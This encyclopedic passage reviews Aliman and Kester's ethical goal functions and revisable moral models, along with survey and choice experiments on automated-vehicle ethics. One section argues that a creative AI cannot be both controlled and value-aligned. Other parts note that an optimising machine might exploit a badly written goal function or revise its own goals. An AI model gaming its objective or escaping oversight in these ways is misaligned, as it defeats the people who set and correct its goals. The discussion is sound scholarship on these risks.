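- i stands for each cluster in turn, from 1 to j, the number of clusters.
- Cᵢ is a cluster of related things that scientists can measure, such as the speed of a vehicle and its distance from pedestrians.
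- fₙᵢ is the preference function that person n chooses for that cluster. It may be a straight line, or a curve on which the first improvements count most.
- wₙᵢ is the weight that person n gives to the cluster. Each person's weights add up to 1.
- The two Σ signs add the results over all clusters and all people.

Legal rules can limit which actions the machine may consider. Aliman and Kester compare the procedure to a vote in which each person divides their ballot among the things they care about. People have to agree on what may count, how to add up the votes and how to check the result, but not on the weights.

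In an invented example, three residents set the goals of a delivery van that can drive down a street slowly or fast. Safety and punctuality scores each range from 0 to 1, and all three residents use them without adjustment. Driving slowly scores 0.9 for safety and 0.4 for punctuality, while driving fast scores 0.5 for safety and 0.9 for punctuality.

| Resident | Weight on safety | Weight on punctuality | Slow | Fast |
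|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Ben | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Carla | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Total | | | 1.90 | 2.14 |

The van drives fast. If only Ann's children play in that street, the other two have outvoted the person who bears the risk. The formula does not give more weight to the people a decision affects most, so a society that wants to protect them would have to add a legal constraint.

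Equal weights also guarantee equal influence only if everyone's preference functions have the same range. If Ann could choose a function for safety that runs up to 100 while everyone else's stop at 1, her vote would decide every case. The formula does not set a common range, so somebody would have to impose one.

Aliman and Kester also allow a group of experts, for example from the legislature, to estimate what society would choose. This would be quicker, but the weights would be the experts' guesses about other people's values. Either way, much of the power lies in the earlier decision about what may count, because nobody can give weight to something that is not on the list. People not yet born have no vote, so they affect the machine's decisions only as far as present voters care about them.

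### When society is wrong or surprised

A goal function that faithfully represents a society's judgements will include its prejudices. In a society that approved of slavery, the procedure could have produced a function that protected slavery, especially if slaves had no vote.

Aliman and Kester answer this partly with the simulations, which might let people feel what a policy does to others, and partly with regular updates. They also suggest well-being as the final goal, and measuring it could reveal suffering that voters overlook. They add that if everyone reached a high level of well-being, people's experiences and surroundings would become more alike, and their moral judgements might converge.

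These measures could help, but they all depend on whom a society chooses to include and measure. Regular updates can also make matters worse. Under Schein and Gray's theory, on which the "Requisite Variety" paper relies, discussion can polarise moral judgements over time, and each new version of the function would then take in the more extreme views. Aliman and Kester could reply that they never claimed the framework determines what is right. That reply is consistent, but anyone who wants to call a society's goal function unjust then needs an ethical theory from outside the framework.

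The formula can still score scenarios that nobody foresaw, but the preference functions come from people who had familiar situations in mind, so the functions may not fit very different ones. A machine that searches for the highest score is also likely to find outcomes that the function scores too highly. Perverse instantiation could therefore recur if the function leaves out any consideration or measures it badly.

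Aliman and Kester admit that goal functions can only be approximated, because people cannot score every possible future. They expect even an approximation to improve a society's ethical decisions if people keep correcting it. The two 2019 papers contain no test of this. Aliman and Kester argue from existing research in psychology and neuroscience, and the "Requisite Variety" paper lists the first experiments as future work.

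## Revisable moral models and their use, 2020 to 2026

Augmented utilitarianism left designers with the practical problem of describing the values of people who disagree about ethics and may change their minds. Aliman and Kester addressed this in "Moral programming", their 2022 chapter in the book *Moral Design and Technology*. They propose a heuristic moral model, which is a provisional, machine-readable description of a person's or group's values. It can be a set of rules, a utility function or a knowledge graph (a map of concepts and their relations). The user fills in the model for a small-scale product. If a system operates in public, the organisation responsible for operating it does so, ideally within limits set by law.

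### Four elements of a moral judgement

Before a machine can apply anyone's values, somebody has to decide what a description of a moral event should contain. Aliman and Kester compare this to hearing an unfamiliar language, when a listener cannot tell where one word ends and the next begins. They look for the smallest set of elements that can still express most of the ethical frameworks a society might choose, since every extra parameter takes computing power. They arrive at four:

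- **Perceiver:** the person who judges the event.
- **Agent:** the person or machine that acts.
- **Action:** what the agent does.
- **Patient:** whoever the action affects.

In 2019, Aliman and Kester had already called for information about all four. They now cite further evidence that moral judgements depend on more than the outcome. In one study, people considered a crash more severe if a self-driving car was involved than if a human was driving, whatever the cause. People also tend to judge an event with more distance when they read about it in a second language.

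In an invented example, a care robot locks the front door at night so that a man with dementia cannot wander off. The robot is the agent, locking the door is the action and the man is the patient. His daughter is relieved, but his brother thinks the robot has imprisoned him. A model with only an agent, an action and a patient could not represent this disagreement between two perceivers. The scheme does not resolve the disagreement, because Aliman and Kester leave the choice of values to whoever fills in the model.

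### Why people have to be able to revise the model

Aliman and Kester follow the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that all knowledge is fallible. For example, people cannot prove that all swans are white, however many white swans they see. Moral beliefs are fallible too, so nobody has to prove that a moral model is right before using it. A society can start from any reasonable and consistent position, such as its laws, a traditional ethical theory or the United Nations' development goals, and correct it through the feedback loop. It can also test rival models against each other in simulations.

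People also think of new options. Suppose a council is debating how fast delivery vans may drive past a school, and someone suggests delivering after the children have gone home. No weighting of speed against safety would have produced that idea. Aliman and Kester therefore regard every moral model as a temporary approximation.

They are wary of leaving the machine to deal with doubts about ethics. Eckersley, whose case against fixed utility functions they had answered in 2019, suggested building moral uncertainty into the utility function. One way to do this is to give each ethical view a probability. Suppose a society is 60% confident that a car should obey traffic law and 40% confident that it should minimise harm. An ambulance needs to pass, and the car can make room only by illegally mounting the pavement. Staying put scores 1 on the legal view and 0.2 on the harm view, while moving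 scores 0 and 1.

Stay: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68

Move: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.40

The car stays and blocks the ambulance. Aliman and Kester object that people may reasonably act against the view they think most likely, for instance to test it, or may think of an option that has no score yet. They argue that a machine with the same freedom to ignore its probabilities would be out of control. They compare leaving the decision to the machine with letting it throw dice, which makes it harder to hold anyone accountable and excludes people from the choice. In their view, an uncertain machine should ask a person.

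The comparison with dice does not fit the calculation above, which gives the same answer every time. The arithmetic is also the same as for a weighted sum with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, which Aliman and Kester accept. The difference is who can change the numbers. People who set weights have made a decision and can answer for it, but if the 0.6 is a degree of belief, a machine might revise it as evidence comes in and so change its own goals. The objection is persuasive against a machine of that kind, but a car with half a second to brake has no time to ask a person.

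The chapter partly addresses this problem of speed. The mathematician Norbert Wiener imagined an automated bottle factory that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner realises that production should have stopped. Some researchers would keep machines artificially slow or limited. Aliman and Kester would rather improve communication in both directions. The machine would monitor signs such as a person's physical arousal, and the person would get a clearer view of the machine's state. They acknowledge that this would add communication overhead and put private data at risk. A car could quickly detect from such signals that its passenger is alarmed, but not whether the cause is the traffic or a phone call.

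### Control and value alignment

Aliman and Kester also restate the AI safety paradox from Aliman's thesis as a general claim that nobody can both control an entity and align values with it. Sharing moral values requires explanatory knowledge, meaning an understanding of why things are as they are. "Type I" systems, which include animals and all present-day AI, cannot consciously create and understand such knowledge, so people can only try to control them. Humans are the only known "Type II" systems, which can do both, but no law of nature rules out an artificial one. People could share values with such a system if it agreed, but they could not control it in the long term, just as they cannot control one another, and enslaving it would be wrong.

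The conclusion depends on strict definitions of alignment and control. Many AI researchers call a system aligned if it reliably does what people intend, and by that standard a machine can be both aligned and under control. Control also comes in degrees, since an employer has some control over an employee who shares the firm's aims. A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. A machine may behave well without understanding why the behaviour is good, so its record in familiar situations is limited evidence of what it will do in new ones.

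### What the proofs of 2026 change

The chapter says that people facing a moral problem can create new solutions, "something present-day AIs cannot". In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. Alpöge guided the early work. The Lean and Mathlib communities (November 2026) certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The Quantum Insider (November 2026) reported in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that an AI research system had proved a long-open conjecture in quantum computing on the third day of a run.

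The claim is therefore false as a general statement about AI. The proofs show less about ethics, because the chapter is about moral problems, and no computer can check the answers to those. But Aliman and Kester gave a general reason for their claim, that such creative work requires explanatory knowledge and present-day AI has none. The proofs show that either these systems have some explanatory knowledge or creating new solutions does not require it.

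The proofs do not show whether the systems consciously understand anything, because Lean checks only whether each step follows from the previous ones. Aliman and Kester define Type II systems by conscious understanding, so an AI could still be Type I however many open mathematical conjectures it proved.

This makes the two types less useful for judging risk. People are hard to control partly because nobody can predict what they will think of next. An AI that invents solutions without consciousness would be similarly unpredictable, but according to the chapter, people could not share values with it. It might also find an unforeseen way to score highly on a badly written goal function. The results of 2026 therefore strengthen the case for revisable models. They also weaken one reason for leaving moral choices to people, and the better reason now is that people can be held responsible for those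 choices.

### Deliberate misuse and false information

From 2020, Aliman and Kester also wrote about false information and people who use AI to do harm. *Facing immersive 'post-truth' in AIVR?* (2020) is about deception where AI and virtual reality meet. They consider "post-truth" a misnomer because people never had direct access to the truth, as perception has always depended on earlier knowledge and on feelings. People can still compare explanations and discard the worse ones. Deception also matters for their own proposal that citizens judge simulated futures in virtual reality, since anyone who tampered with the simulation could influence the machine's goals.

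With Yampolskiy they published *Transdisciplinary AI observatory* (2021), which covers past and possible future harm from AI. One of its conclusions is that "the price of security is eternal creativity". Attackers keep finding new methods, so a fixed list of defences will not last. "Immoral programming", their other chapter in the 2022 book, discusses how malicious people could misuse language models and how defenders could use AI to help devise countermeasures.

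### Goal functions for automated vehicles

Road traffic became the main area in which researchers tried to apply ethical goal functions. Reed (2021) considered when automated vehicles should break traffic rules for safety, such as by speeding or mounting the pavement. The paper concludes that existing rules do not suit such vehicles, but that a separate set would be inappropriate. Instead, government bodies should define ethical goal functions with input from citizens and others concerned. Reed Mobility's *Ethical Roads* (2024) repeats the proposal and credits the concept to Aliman and Kester.

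Chloe Gros (2024), a doctoral researcher at Utrecht, worked with Kester, Werkhoven and Marieke Martens to apply the idea of hybrid AI to cars, placing the goal function in the explicit reasoning layer. They argue against relying on deep learning alone for much the same reasons Kester gave in his 2018 slides. The paper also proposes a way to identify which considerations belong in the goal function, but it includes no experiment.

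Gros, Werkhoven and colleagues, again including Kester, then tried the method on 100 people recruited on campus (*A methodology for ethical decision-making in automated vehicles*, 2025). Participants read about traffic situations and rated the relevance of ten attributes from 1 to 5. In one situation, the brakes of an empty car fail and it has to steer towards either a cashier or a lawyer. Half of the situations were critical, with a high probability of harm, and the others were everyday driving. The table gives the average ratings for six attributes.

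| Attribute | Critical | Non-critical |
|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 4.61 | 3.91 |
| Psychological harm | 3.69 | 2.81 |
| Legality of the car's action | 2.42 | 3.07 |
| Damage to the car | 2.01 | 3.80 |
| Arrival time | 1.99 | 2.37 |
| Social status | 1.86 | 1.63 |

Participants were almost evenly split on whether the attributes were complete, and their suggestions led the researchers to add environmental harm and energy efficiency. The researchers kept the low-scoring attributes because they consider removing them a decision for the legislator.

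They also suggest that the weights may have to change with the level of danger, but the ratings alone do not establish this. If nobody is likely to be hurt, damage to the car may be the main difference between two options, so people will call it relevant even if they always give it the same weight. To measure weights, researchers have to make people trade one attribute against another.

### An experiment with forced choices

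Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, did this with 89 participants, mostly students. Each faced 24 choices between two actions by a car, with the option of choosing neither. The descriptions varied in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility for the danger, how much of life the victim had already lived, legality and environmental harm. After excluding two participants who failed the attention checks, the researchers estimated a coefficient for each level of each attribute. Adding up an option's coefficients gives its utility U, and the model turns the utilities into a probability of choice. Leaving aside the option of choosing neither, the formula is:

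P(A) = e^U(A) / (e^U(A) + e^U(B))

In critical situations, moderate distress had a coefficient of −0.99 and severe trauma −1.54. If two options differ only in this respect, the model predicts that 63% of people will choose the one with moderate distress. High environmental damage had a coefficient of −0.60. Adding it to the milder option reduces that share to 49%, so in this model serious environmental damage roughly cancels the difference between distress and trauma. (The example ignores any effect of the order in which the options appear.)

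Simplified versions of the model correctly predicted 63.8% of choices in data held back for testing, compared with 50% for guessing, so people's choices followed a pattern. The models made errors partly because participants disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. An average function for such a group will often go against what an individual member wants.

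The weights are less certain than the overall accuracy suggests, and a legislature could not safely adopt them unchanged for use in cars. In the full models, 43 pairs of coefficients were so strongly correlated that the researchers could hardly separate their effects from the data, and they dropped or merged some of them to produce the simplified versions. Some estimates are also odd. In critical situations, the penalty for harming someone who had lived part of a life was larger than the penalty for harming someone who had barely begun one, although the idea that everyone deserves a full life implies the reverse.

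The proposed goal function also applies a rule before any weighing. If one option involves at most minor physical harm and the other involves serious injury or death, the car takes the less harmful one. The researchers based this rule on a pilot study with ten people and did not test it in the main experiment, which never offered a choice between the two categories. A real car would also have to compare a small risk of death with a minor injury that is certain. Somebody would have to decide at what probability a situation counts as critical, which is itself a moral decision.

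Many participants considered it ethically problematic to favour the young, yet age influenced their decisions. "Moral programming" had already warned that what people think they ought to do can differ from what they want an AI to do. A function estimated from choices includes the preference for the young, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to forbid that preference.

Gros (2025) warns that people may engage with a dilemma differently depending on whether it is presented as text, images, video or virtual reality. In a doctoral thesis at Utrecht, *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, Gros (2026) reports that more immersive formats led people to focus more on outcomes in their reasoning. This complicates Aliman and Kester's hope that simulations would reveal what people value, because the format can change people's answers.

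The choice experiment produced a first ethical goal function from data. The researchers only proposed the feedback loop that would keep it up to date, and they say the function still needs validation against real behaviour or realistic simulations. Their December 2025 article is Kester's latest known paper. His latest known role is supervising Gros's thesis, dated January 2026, with Werkhoven and Martens.

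### TNO's moral models programme

TNO now has a research programme called Moral Models for AI Safety, which develops methods for use in many fields. TNO's *Developing moral models for AI systems* divides the work into four steps:

1. **Value identification:** find out what people consider important and ethically responsible.
2. **Value specification:** translate this into specific behaviour.
3. **Value implementation:** build that behaviour into the AI system.
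4. **Value alignment:** keep evaluating the system and adapt it to the relevant moral standard.

The vehicle studies fit the first two steps because the ratings helped to identify values and the choice experiment began to specify them. The studies have not yet reached the other two steps. "Value alignment" here means checking and correcting a machine, which "Moral programming" would call control. TNO's description of the programme does not name Kester, so it is unclear whether he is involved.

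In November 2026 TNO drew attention to the monitoring of AI systems in use. TNO's *Safe autonomous systems in an open world* lists an article of 12 November on methods to identify values, translate them into design choices, implement them and monitor them. On 16 November Engineers Online's *TNO ontwikkelt meetinstrument om verantwoord gedrag van AI te controleren* (2026) reported that TNO was developing an instrument to measure how closely AI systems keep to preset values such as privacy and safety. Such an instrument could reveal that a delivery van drives faster past schools than its goal function allows. If the function left out schools, the van would pass the test and parents would still have to report the problem.
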